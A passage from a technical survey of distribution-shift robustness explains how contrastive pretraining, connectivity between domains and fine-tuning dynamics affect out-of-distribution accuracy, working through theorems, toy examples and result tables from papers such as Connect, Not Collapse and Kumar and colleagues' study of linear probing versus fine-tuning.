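### Clocks and butterflies

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, extend the theory to this case. Their simplest example has one node for each combination of class and *domain*, which here means sketch or photo. Four *connectivities* give the edge weights:

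- $\rho$ for the same class and the same domain
- $\alpha$ for the same class in different domains
- $\beta$ for different classes in the same domain
- $\gamma$ for different classes in different domains

With the nodes in the order clock sketch, clock photo, butterfly sketch, butterfly photo, the matrix of weights is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\rho&\alpha&\beta&\gamma\\ \alpha&\rho&\gamma&\beta\\ \beta&\gamma&\rho&\alpha\\ \gamma&\beta&\alpha&\rho\end{pmatrix}.$$

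Its eigenvectors are the same for any choice of weights. The table gives their signs and their eigenvalues for two choices, both with $\rho=10$ and $\beta=4$.

| Direction | Signs, in the same order | Eigenvalue | $\alpha=3$, $\gamma=1$ | $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + + + + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 18 | 18 |
| Domain | + − + − | $\rho-\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ | 10 | 10 |
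| Class | + + − − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 8 | 4 |
| Mixed | + − − + | $\rho-\alpha-\beta+\gamma$ | 4 | 8 |

A network with three features has to drop one direction, and with $\alpha=3$ and $\gamma=1$ it drops the mixed direction. Up to a common factor, the features of a clock sketch are then $(\sqrt{18},\sqrt{10},\sqrt8)$ and those of a butterfly sketch are $(\sqrt{18},\sqrt{10},-\sqrt8)$. The two sketches differ only in the third feature, so a maximum-margin head trained on them uses only that feature. The third feature is also positive for the clock photo and negative for the butterfly photo, so the head classifies both photos correctly.

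With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=3$, clock sketches have stronger links to butterfly photos than to clock photos. The network now drops the class direction and keeps the mixed one. A head trained on the sketches learns that a positive value means "clock". But the clock photo has a negative value and the butterfly photo a positive one, so the head gets every photo wrong, even though the features still separate the two kinds of photo perfectly.

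### The general theorem

Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for $r$ classes and $n$ images of each class in each domain. They use a *stochastic block model*, a random graph in which each pair of images has an edge with probability $\rho$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$. The theorem requires

$$\rho>\max\{\alpha,\beta\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\{\alpha,\beta\}>\gamma.$$

An augmentation must be less likely to change both class and domain than to change only one of them, and most likely to change neither. With $r+1$ features and a small enough penalty $\eta$ on the head's weights, the error on the unlabelled domain is then at most of the order

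$$\frac{\mathrm{poly}(r)}{\eta^4\,(\min\{\alpha,\beta\}-\gamma)^2\,n}$$

with probability at least 0.999, once $n$ is large enough.

The proof also covers more than two domains. With $m$ domains, the class direction in the first example has an eigenvalue of $6+2(m-1)$, while the mixed directions stay at 4. Going from two domains to four raises the class eigenvalue from 8 to 12, which makes the class direction easier to tell apart from the mixed ones.

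### Domains that stay distinguishable

A common approach to domain shift is to make the features *domain-invariant*, so that they don't indicate whether an image is a sketch or a photo. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) does this by training the feature extractor against a classifier that predicts the domain. The older discrepancy bounds from the coverage account seem to support this approach, because they penalize differences between the two domains.

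Contrastive features don't meet this requirement. Shen and colleagues prove that, under the theorem's conditions, a linear classifier can identify the domain from these features with low error. In the four-node example, the second feature identifies it perfectly. One linear head could predict "clock" for every image, and another could predict "clock" for sketches and "butterfly" for photos. These two heads agree on every sketch and disagree on every photo, so the older bound's penalty is at its maximum, even though the head trained on sketches makes no errors.

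Measurements on real images agree with the theorem. Shen and colleagues applied the contrastive method SwAV to DomainNet, a collection of photos, sketches, paintings and clipart. Linear classifiers distinguishing two domains within one class had 7.5% error on SwAV features and 13.6% on DANN features. Distinguishing two classes within one domain was about as hard on SwAV features, with 7.0% error.

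The class and domain directions were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.02. This is weak evidence, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. Class directions fitted separately in the two domains partly agreed, which is more informative. Their average cosine was 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17, an animal dataset whose two domains contain different subtypes of each class.

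A model can mislabel images even when its features are domain-invariant. In another example by Shen and colleagues, four clock-butterfly pairs form a ring, and only one pair has labels. Augmentations of the labelled images can produce the two neighbouring pairs but not the opposite one. ERM can therefore assign any labels to the opposite pair, and DANN can swap its clock and butterfly while keeping the features perfectly domain-invariant, so either method can mislabel a third of the unlabelled images. Contrastive pretraining also uses the links between unlabelled images, and a head on its features classifies all of them correctly if $\alpha>\beta+\gamma$.

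### Which connectivities matter?

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) object in *Beyond Separability* that the block model is too symmetric to be realistic. Their more general theorem requires links between the same class in different domains to clearly outweigh links between different classes in different domains. In one version, each unlabelled image must have at least eight times as much edge weight to its own class in the labelled domain as to any other class there. The same-class links must also not be too weak compared with all the links leaving a cluster. The theorem doesn't require $\beta$ to be larger than $\gamma$.

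The four-node example shows why $\beta$ may not matter. If the network keeps all four directions, the maximum-margin head gives the clock photo a score proportional to $\alpha-\gamma$, the strength of the photo's link to the clock sketch minus that of its link to the butterfly sketch. $\beta$ cancels out. If the network keeps only three directions and $\alpha>\gamma>\beta$, it drops the domain direction, and the score is the same.

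For real graphs, the proof replaces single links with random walks. A walk that starts at a clock photo should reach clock sketches more often than butterfly sketches. With longer walks, the proof works with fewer features, but this difference shrinks. With $\alpha=3$ and $\gamma=1$, the odds in favour of the clock sketch are 3 to 1 after one step and about 1.5 to 1 after two.

This analysis led to a new kind of head, which compares an image's features with the average features of each labelled class and gives more weight to directions in which the features vary more. On Living-17, it reached 72.0% accuracy in the unlabelled domain, or 67.4% without the extra weighting. An ordinary linear head on the same features reached 54.7%, which means that much of the error came from the head, as it did with spurious features.

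### Accuracy against other methods

Shen and colleagues pretrained networks on unlabelled images from both domains, then trained them on labelled images from only one. They compared this with ERM, DANN and SENTRY, which also trains on its own predictions for the unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy in the unlabelled domain, using whichever augmentations worked better for each of those three methods. Entity-30 is built like Living-17 but covers more kinds of object. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are both sets of small images.

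| Test | ERM | DANN | SENTRY | Contrastive | Contrastive, more domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 31.6% | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Entity-30 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 75.4% | not tested |

Contrastive pretraining is competitive with methods designed for this problem, but not clearly better. Shen and colleagues gave the other methods an advantage by tuning them for accuracy in the unlabelled domain. However, SENTRY did better when they stopped its training where accuracy in the labelled domain was highest. It then scored 79.2% on Living-17 and 63.5% on Entity-30, ahead of contrastive pretraining on both.

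The last column shows the effect of adding unlabelled images from further domains. On DomainNet, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points for pairs that included photos and 11.8 points for pairs that didn't. For transfer from clipart to paintings, for example, accuracy rose from 25.1% to 41.7%. Photos may connect the other styles, which would fit the theory, but they may also help because they add more or better training images.

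### Does connectivity predict accuracy?

Nobody can compute the connectivities of real images exactly, so Shen and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell two groups of augmented images apart and measuring its error. For example, if the classifier often confuses clock sketches with clock photos, $\alpha$ is high. On DomainNet, the average estimates were 27.4% for $\alpha$, 32.9% for $\beta$ and 25.1% for $\gamma$. On Living-17, they were 36.6%, 21.4% and 19.6%. Both datasets satisfy the condition that $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

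They then fitted a formula to the 12 DomainNet pairs:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx(\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9}\,(\beta/\gamma)^{2.7},$$

where accuracy means the improvement over the worst labelled domain for the same unlabelled domain. The formula explained 78% of the variance ($R^2=0.78$) for SwAV. Refitted to two other contrastive methods, it gave 0.79 and 0.60, compared with an average of 0.21 for DANN and SENTRY. A general difference in difficulty between the pairs would probably have affected all the methods, so this contrast supports the theory. But 12 points are few, and they aren't independent, because training on sketches and testing on photos involves the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ as the reverse.

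Shen and colleagues tested the effect of connectivity more directly on Living-17. They trained a classifier to identify an image's domain, then pretrained only on the images it classified most confidently, which removed the images that bridge the domains. At all five dataset sizes, accuracy in the unlabelled domain was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Pretraining on the images classified least confidently did not cause this loss. The experiment used only the 4 of 17 classes whose domains the classifier could tell apart with over 70% accuracy.

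### Where the explanation has trouble

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) found that pretraining hardly helped on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in photos from cameras at new locations. It helped enormously on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with images from different hospitals. They also studied AstroClassification, in which a model learns to classify nearby astronomical objects by their changing brightness and is tested on mostly distant ones. For this task, they pretrained the network to fill in missing measurements, a method related to contrastive learning.

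They combined pretraining with *targeted augmentations*, which are applied during training on the labelled data to imitate the expected shift. For iWildCam, these paste an animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that have photographed the same species. For Camelyon17, they vary the colours of the tissue stain, and for AstroClassification, they simulate moving an object farther away. The table gives accuracy on the new distribution, except for iWildCam, where it gives macro F1, an average over species.

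| Dataset | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | From scratch | Pretrained | Targeted, no pretraining | Pretrained and targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 36.9 |
| AstroClassification | 0.287 | 0.159 | 0.097 | 61.3 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 79.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 65.2 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 94.9 |

Qu and Xie attribute the poor result on iWildCam to its connectivity, since $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$ there. This explanation is doubtful. The difference is tiny, and the estimates come from only 15 random pairs of class and domain. HaoChen and colleagues' 2022 theorem also doesn't require $\gamma$ to be smaller than $\beta$. The ratio $\alpha/\gamma$, which mattered most on DomainNet, is 1.53 on iWildCam and only 1.05 on Camelyon17, so it would predict the opposite result.

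A difference in the pretraining data may explain more. The Camelyon17 network was pretrained on unlabelled images from that dataset, while the iWildCam network was pretrained on ImageNet, so the connectivities measured on iWildCam describe a graph that the network never trained on. CLIP, which was pretrained on far broader data, scored 42.8 on iWildCam after ordinary fine-tuning, but it is also a much larger network.

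On iWildCam, targeted augmentations provided much of the improvement that pretraining had not, but they worked almost as well without pretraining. They also raised the pretrained network's score on familiar cameras from 46.4 to 51.7, so the gap between familiar and new cameras shrank only from 15.2 to 14.8. On AstroClassification, combining pretraining with targeted augmentations worked much better than either method alone.

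In Qu and Xie's version of the ring example, pretraining connects the unlabelled pairs to each other correctly but connects the labelled pair to them the wrong way round, so a head trained on the pretrained features misclassifies every unlabelled image. Targeted augmentations correct the connection to the labelled pair but reach only one of the three unlabelled pairs. When the two methods are combined, the head classifies every image correctly.

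### How strong should augmentations be?

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, show that a low contrastive loss doesn't guarantee useful features. A network could give all augmented copies of an image identical features and spread the features of different images evenly, regardless of class. This minimizes the loss, but a classifier based on the average features of each class would do hardly better than guessing.

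Overlapping augmentations prevent this. Crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre, so the network has to give the crops similar features, which brings the two cars together. In this theory, the nodes are the original images, and two of them share an edge if some augmentation of one matches some augmentation of the other. If the images of each class form a connected graph, then

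$$L_{\text{class}}\ \le\ L_{\text{contrast}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\delta}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss of a classifier based on class averages, and $L_{\text{contrast}}$ is the contrastive loss, both rescaled to be comparable. $D$ is the largest radius, in links, of any class's graph, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the features of two copies of one image. $\delta$ is the probability that two copies belong to different classes, and $M$ is the number of random images the loss compares with each image. With $D=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the second term is 0.2.

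Stronger augmentations create more overlap and so shorten the chains within a class. If they are too strong, they also create overlap between classes, for example when a crop is so small that it could show either a car or a pen. Zhang and colleagues use the theory to derive a measure of overlap that needs no labels and tracks accuracy on later tasks well.

The theory assumes a single data distribution, so it doesn't directly address distribution shift. If clock photos and clock sketches belonged to one connected graph and $\varepsilon$ were 0, all clocks would have identical features, which couldn't distinguish photos from sketches. SwAV's features on DomainNet are clearly not close to this limit. Shen and colleagues' theory has a weaker condition, under which the domains' features may stay far apart as long as their classes line up.

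### Domains missing from pretraining

All the guarantees for a new domain assume that pretraining includes unlabelled images from it. Without those images, the new domain isn't part of the graph, and the loss doesn't constrain its features. On Living-17, Shen and colleagues measured 62.7% accuracy after pretraining on the labelled domain alone, about the same as ERM's 63.3%. Pretraining on the unlabelled domain alone gave 70.4%, and pretraining on both gave 75.1%.

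This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its varied training images. Web collections contain drawings as well as photos, so they can supply both the new domain and the images that connect it to others. But Kempf and colleagues found a gain on sketches even with no sketches in training. The theory doesn't explain this gain, which requires the network to also generalize to images outside the graph.

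The theorems also assume a fixed feature extractor, but Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all layers in most of their experiments. Fine-tuning all layers can damage pretrained features.

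## On which inputs can the pretrained starting point matter after fine-tuning?

Where the fine-tuning data allow only one good solution, a model should reach it from any starting point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore argue that pretraining makes a model more robust only on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. It can help with night photos after fine-tuning on daytime photos, but it can't correct a bias in the daytime photos, such as most cats being indoors.

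### A theorem about the initial weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. The classifier has weights $w$, and gradient descent minimizes

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w^\top x_i}\right)$$

on $n$ fine-tuning examples with labels $y_i$ of 1 or −1. The theorem has two conditions. First, the inputs must lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer dimensions than the whole input space, so some directions never vary in the data. Second, the loss must have a minimum. It has none if a linear classifier can get every label right, because larger weights would then always lower the loss further. With a suitable learning rate, the weights converge to

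$$\hat w = w^*+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first part, $w^*$, lies in $W$ and depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second part is the component of the initial weights orthogonal to $W$.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every step therefore stays within $W$ and leaves the orthogonal component unchanged. Within $W$ the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point.

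Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives only two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is 1 indoors and −1 outdoors, and the second, $x_2$, is 0 by day and 1 at night. The fine-tuning photos are the usual daytime ones, with a 90% correlation between animal and setting. Fine-tuning moves the weight on $x_1$ to 2.20, as before, and leaves the weight on $x_2$ at its starting value. The table compares three starting points, assuming cats and dogs are equally common and the night photos have the same correlation between animal and setting as the fine-tuning photos.

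| Starting point | Initial weights | Final weights | Accuracy by day | By day, settings reversed | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.5, −3) | (2.20, −3) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Broad pretraining | (0, 0) | (2.20, 0) | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Pretraining with mostly cats at night | (0, 3) | (2.20, 3) | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Broad pretraining gave the second model zero weight on both setting and lighting. Fine-tuning changes the weight on setting but leaves the weight on lighting at zero. A pretrained start can also carry over an unwanted bias, as in the third model, which classifies every night photo as a cat. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a real case from Hadi Salman and colleagues, in which a network pretrained on ImageNet was still highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

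The starting point can be irrelevant even for an input outside the support. If $x_1$ were 5 in some test photo, a value that no training photo had, the first weight would still be 2.20 from every start. In the theorem, the start matters only for inputs outside the subspace.

### Experiments on ImageNet

Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, so whether it applies to them has to be tested empirically. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the usual trend to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNetV2, none of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 points. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes, some were far above the trend.

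To find out whether support explains the difference, they altered ImageNet in four ways.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 of the 1,000 classes supply 20% of the images | The same 500 supply 80% | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
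| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

After fine-tuning, CLIP and AugReg, another pretrained image model, had effective robustness close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts. Neither training the head before the other layers (LP-FT) nor starting CLIP with a head built from the class names helped with the in-support shifts. The trend line here came from a single network at different stages of training, a weaker baseline than the 78 models.

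There were two exceptions. Pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. A CLIP model that started with the class-name head also stayed robust to the spurious tint if fine-tuning used a low learning rate or stopped early. The theorem doesn't rule out the second exception because it describes where training ends up. However, these CLIP models were generally less accurate on both distributions.

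### Dividing natural shifts

Natural test sets mix familiar and unfamiliar images, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided three of them. For each test set, they trained a classifier to tell its images from ImageNet images, then used the classifier's confidence to estimate the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ImageNet}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

They counted an image as in-support if this ratio was at least 0.2.

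| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very low on both parts |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |

The out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images, measured by how many of the models trained from scratch got each image wrong. The advantage shrank but remained large. A few images could still noticeably change the in-support result for sketches, because there are 162 of them and each counts for 0.6 points of accuracy.

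ImageNetV2 is a problem for the method, which assigns four fifths of the images to the out-of-support part even though pretraining hardly helps there and the two parts look alike. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 resembles ImageNet so closely that extrapolation isn't the main difficulty, and that accuracy falls because more of its images are hard.

The threshold and the definition of support can also classify the same input differently. Outdoor cats make up 5% of the photos before the cat-and-dog reversal and 45% after it, a ratio of 0.11. This method would count them as out-of-support, although the reversal is the standard example of an in-support shift. The same reasoning may explain the exception with the 90% tint, where images with a random tint are about ten times rarer in training than in the test. In practice, then, the two kinds of shift differ by degree, which makes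 the distinction much like the weight ratio in the coverage account.

### Correcting the bias separately

If pretraining helps with extrapolation and not with bias, it should combine well with methods that target bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMOW satellite images, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on images from 2016 and 2017. They measured worst-group accuracy across regions, so a good score required a model to be accurate on the later images in every region.

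Pretraining and last-layer retraining each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different test images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. However, last-layer retraining used validation images from outside the training distribution, so the new layer may have adapted to the later period as well as to the regions.

In a second test, 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a tint specific to their class, and the test images had random tints and a black border. Pretraining and balancing the training tints corrected more of the same images than in the first test, probably because every test image had both a random tint and a border. Combining them gave the highest test accuracy but not the highest effective robustness.

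The most practical result comes from classifying hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset had little effective robustness in worst-group accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on just 64 images: 32 photos of women and a copy of each in which an image-editing program had changed the hair colour to the other class. They discarded any edits outside the hair, so the two classes matched in age, hairstyle and everything else except hair colour. This model was accurate and much more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full dataset.

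Networks trained from scratch on such pairs were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more images. Pretraining also improved transfer from women to men, although the 64 fine-tuning images showed only women. The theorem suggests why leaving men out might do no harm. If gender never varies in the fine-tuning data, the weight on gender stays where pretraining left it, whereas fine-tuning on the full dataset pushes that weight towards the bias.

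An ordinary set of 64 photos of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well than the edited pairs. Making the pairs requires knowing only which feature should determine the label, because the editing balances all other features, including those nobody has thought of.

### Can pretraining help with bias after all?

The theorem assumes that a model's inputs are fixed. In a deep network, the inputs to the head are features that pretraining helped to form, so two starting points can give the head different information about the same photo. An apparent counterexample is Izmailov and colleagues' finding that pretraining improves the core features that last-layer retraining recovers, even on datasets whose main problem is bias.

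Pretraining can supply a feature while biased fine-tuning data still determine how much that feature affects predictions. Among Izmailov and colleagues' 78 networks for CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy was 51% with the original heads and 92.2% with new ones. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) reports that fitting a linear head can make CLIP less robust across groups, even though the features don't change.

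But a core feature can outweigh the bias if the network recognizes it accurately enough. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, if pretraining raises the network's accuracy at recognizing shape from 85% to 99%, the classifier follows shape instead of setting on every photo, and its accuracy after the reversal rises from 10% to 99%.

Something similar may have happened on Waterbirds, where one of Izmailov and colleagues' pretrained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% with its original head. Such a gain may not show up as effective robustness. In the example, accuracy before the reversal also rises, from 90% to 99%, so the trend among models trained from scratch may already predict much of the improvement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that on in-support shifts, a pretrained model does about as well as one trained from scratch would at the same in-distribution accuracy. Pretraining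 could still help with bias by raising that accuracy.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that models such as BERT resist spurious correlations because they generalize well from the few training examples where those correlations don't hold. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) also attributed the benefit of pretraining on images to better generalization from under-represented groups.

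Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as consistent with their view, since generalizing from a few examples is a kind of extrapolation. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because many benefits on in-support shifts could count as extrapolation if the term includes learning from rare training examples.

In theory, the starting point can also affect the answer on inputs within the support when the sample is small. The data source may produce outdoor cats, but 20 photos drawn from it have about a 12% chance of containing no exception to the pattern. A sample without exceptions can't determine how to weigh shape against setting.

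Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out how this happens in *diagonal linear networks*, where each weight $\beta_j$ of a linear predictor is built from products of weights in two layers. Before fine-tuning, they reset the network so that it outputs 0 for every input. In the logistic-regression theorem, zero initial weights would leave no trace of pretraining. Here pretraining still matters, because the first layer keeps larger weights for features that the earlier task used, and fine-tuning can increase their influence more easily. In one limiting case, fine-tuning finds the solution that fits the data with the smallest value of

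$$\sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2}{|b_j|},$$

where $b_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after pretraining.

Suppose shape and setting agree in every fine-tuning photo, and their weights must add up to 1 to fit the labels. If pretraining gave shape a weight of 0.9 and setting 0.1, the weights stay the same after fine-tuning, and an outdoor cat scores 0.8. If pretraining weighted the two equally, the cat scores 0, which favors neither label. Adding one outdoor cat to the fine-tuning data would make the weights 1 and 0 from either starting point.

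The influence of pretraining can disappear, for example when the initial weights are very large. Anguita and colleagues found some support for this when they pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. The network did worse on the new classes when its initial weights were larger. They tested accuracy on the new task, not robustness to distribution shift. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that inherited features change which solution fine-tuning tends to reach.

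### Later evidence

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) comes close to an independent test of whether a better pretrained model removes a bias in the fine-tuning data. The study fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters on four datasets with spurious correlations. Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy only when the training classes were suitably balanced. Otherwise, they did no better or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. These results are consistent with the view that a better pretrained model doesn't remove the bias, but the study varied network size, not whether the networks were pretrained.

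*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of further training language models, with spurious correlations of 10% and 90%. The stronger correlation often lowered performance, but not always, and the best method depended on the task.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adds a pretraining stage that teaches a network to give an object the same features against many random backgrounds. The paper describes the resulting network as resilient even to a 100% correlation between object and background in the later training data. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' account, despite appearing to be an exception, because test images that break a perfect correlation are out-of-support, where they expect pretraining to help.

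A more serious difficulty is that the theorem may not describe how language models behave on inputs far from the fine-tuning data. In the theorem, fine-tuning has no effect on inputs orthogonal to the data, so pretraining determines the model's behaviour on them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour on such inputs too. For example, if every fine-tuning example contains insecure code written as if by a malicious person, the model becomes more likely to adopt that persona on any prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with code.

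## Why can fine-tuning lose the robustness that pretraining gave?

Fine-tuning a network with one trainable layer can't change its predictions on inputs orthogonal to the fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning one with two layers can. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the features of these inputs stay as pretraining left them, while the head changes to fit the fine-tuning data, whose features are also changing. A model that starts with perfect features can therefore still end up wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

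### How the head and the features come apart

The network in this theory computes $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where the matrix $B$ is a linear feature extractor and $v$ is the head. For one example with squared loss, the gradients are

$$\nabla_B=2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_v=2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,Bx.$$

A training step on $x$ changes the features of another input $u$ in proportion to $x^\top u$. If $u$ is orthogonal to all the fine-tuning inputs, its features never change. But all inputs share the same head, so a change to the head still affects the prediction for $u$.

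Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$. In the fine-tuning data $x_2$ is always 0, like a property that appears only in night photos when all the training photos were taken in daytime. Pretraining has learned a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with the correct values $b_1=0.6$ and $b_2=0.8$. The head multiplies this feature by $v$, so the correct head is $v=1$.

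Linear probing finds this head, because only $v=1$ gives the correct output of 0.6 for the input $(1,0)$. The head also correctly predicts 0.80 for the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$.

Fine-tuning normally starts with a random or zero head. Starting from $v=0$, the weight $b_2$ stays at 0.8, while $v$ and $b_1$ change together. Let $e=0.6-v\,b_1$ be the remaining error on the input $(1,0)$. With very small steps, the two weights change at the rates

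$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2e\,b_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{db_1}{dt}=2e\,v,$$

so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ both grow at the rate $4e\,v\,b_1$. The difference between the squared head and the squared length of the feature weights therefore never changes:

$$v^2-(b_1^2+b_2^2)=0-1=-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v^2-b_1^2=-0.36.$$

Training ends when $v\,b_1=0.6$. Substituting $b_1=0.6/v$ gives $v^4+0.36\,v^2-0.36=0$, so $v\approx0.67$ and $b_1\approx0.90$. The network now fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but for $(0,1)$ it predicts $0.67\times0.8\approx0.53$ instead of 0.80.

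Stopping earlier would make this worse, because the head rises steadily from 0 and never gets past 0.67. A head of 1 would be right for the unfamiliar input, but because the difference is conserved, $b_1$ would then have to be 1.17, and the network would predict 1.17 instead of 0.6 on the training data. The general proof uses the same conflict between fitting the training data and getting the unfamiliar input right.

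### The lower bound

Let $v_\star$ and $B_\star$ be the correct head and features, and let $w_\star=B_\star^\top v_\star$ be the weights of the true rule. Kumar and colleagues prove that at every moment of fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\varepsilon\right).$$

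- $L_{\text{OOD}}$ is the mean squared error on the test distribution.
- $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the mean squared size of the test inputs along the direction in which they are smallest. It is zero if the test inputs leave some direction out entirely.
- $k$ is the number of features. $\theta$ is the largest angle between the space of the pretrained feature weights and the directions missing from the fine-tuning data. The bound says nothing if some feature depends only on directions that the data contain, because $\cos\theta$ is then 0.
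- $\varphi^2=|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the initial head $v_0$ is from the correct one.
- $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the pretrained features and the correct ones.

In the example, $\cos\theta=0.8$, $\varepsilon=0$, and $k$, $\varphi$ and $\|w_\star\|$ are all 1. If the test inputs have a mean square of 1 in both directions, the bound is $0.8/4=0.2$. The actual root-mean-square error is 0.27.

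The bound is weaker when the pretrained features are worse, because errors in the features can cancel the errors from fine-tuning. Suppose pretraining had found the poor feature $0.28x_1+0.96x_2$, and the correct prediction for $(0,1)$ is 0.80. Linear probing would need a head of 2.14 to fit the training data and would predict 2.06, while fine-tuning would predict 0.72.

As the pretrained features approach the correct ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. This result assumes that the fine-tuning data vary in more directions than there are features, so that they determine the head. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the features are slightly wrong, because only fine-tuning can correct them.

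LP-FT, which trains the head first and then all layers, is meant to combine the two advantages. In the example, the first stage sets the head to 1. The training error is then zero, so the second stage does not change the features. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT has no OOD error when the features are perfect, but linear probing alone would do equally well in that case. They have no upper bound on its error when the features are imperfect, so the evidence for using LP-FT then is experimental.

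### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on deep networks with good pretrained features, including CLIP and networks pretrained with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. The table gives average accuracies.

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
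| Out-of-distribution | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, but its advantage was 18 points on ImageNet-R and only 2.5 on Entity-30. The largest gap, 24 points, was on DomainNet, where the networks trained on sketches and had to classify photos, clipart and paintings. Fine-tuning also did worse on new sketches, perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 images, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of the gap. Without DomainNet, the average advantage would be about 5 points instead of 7.

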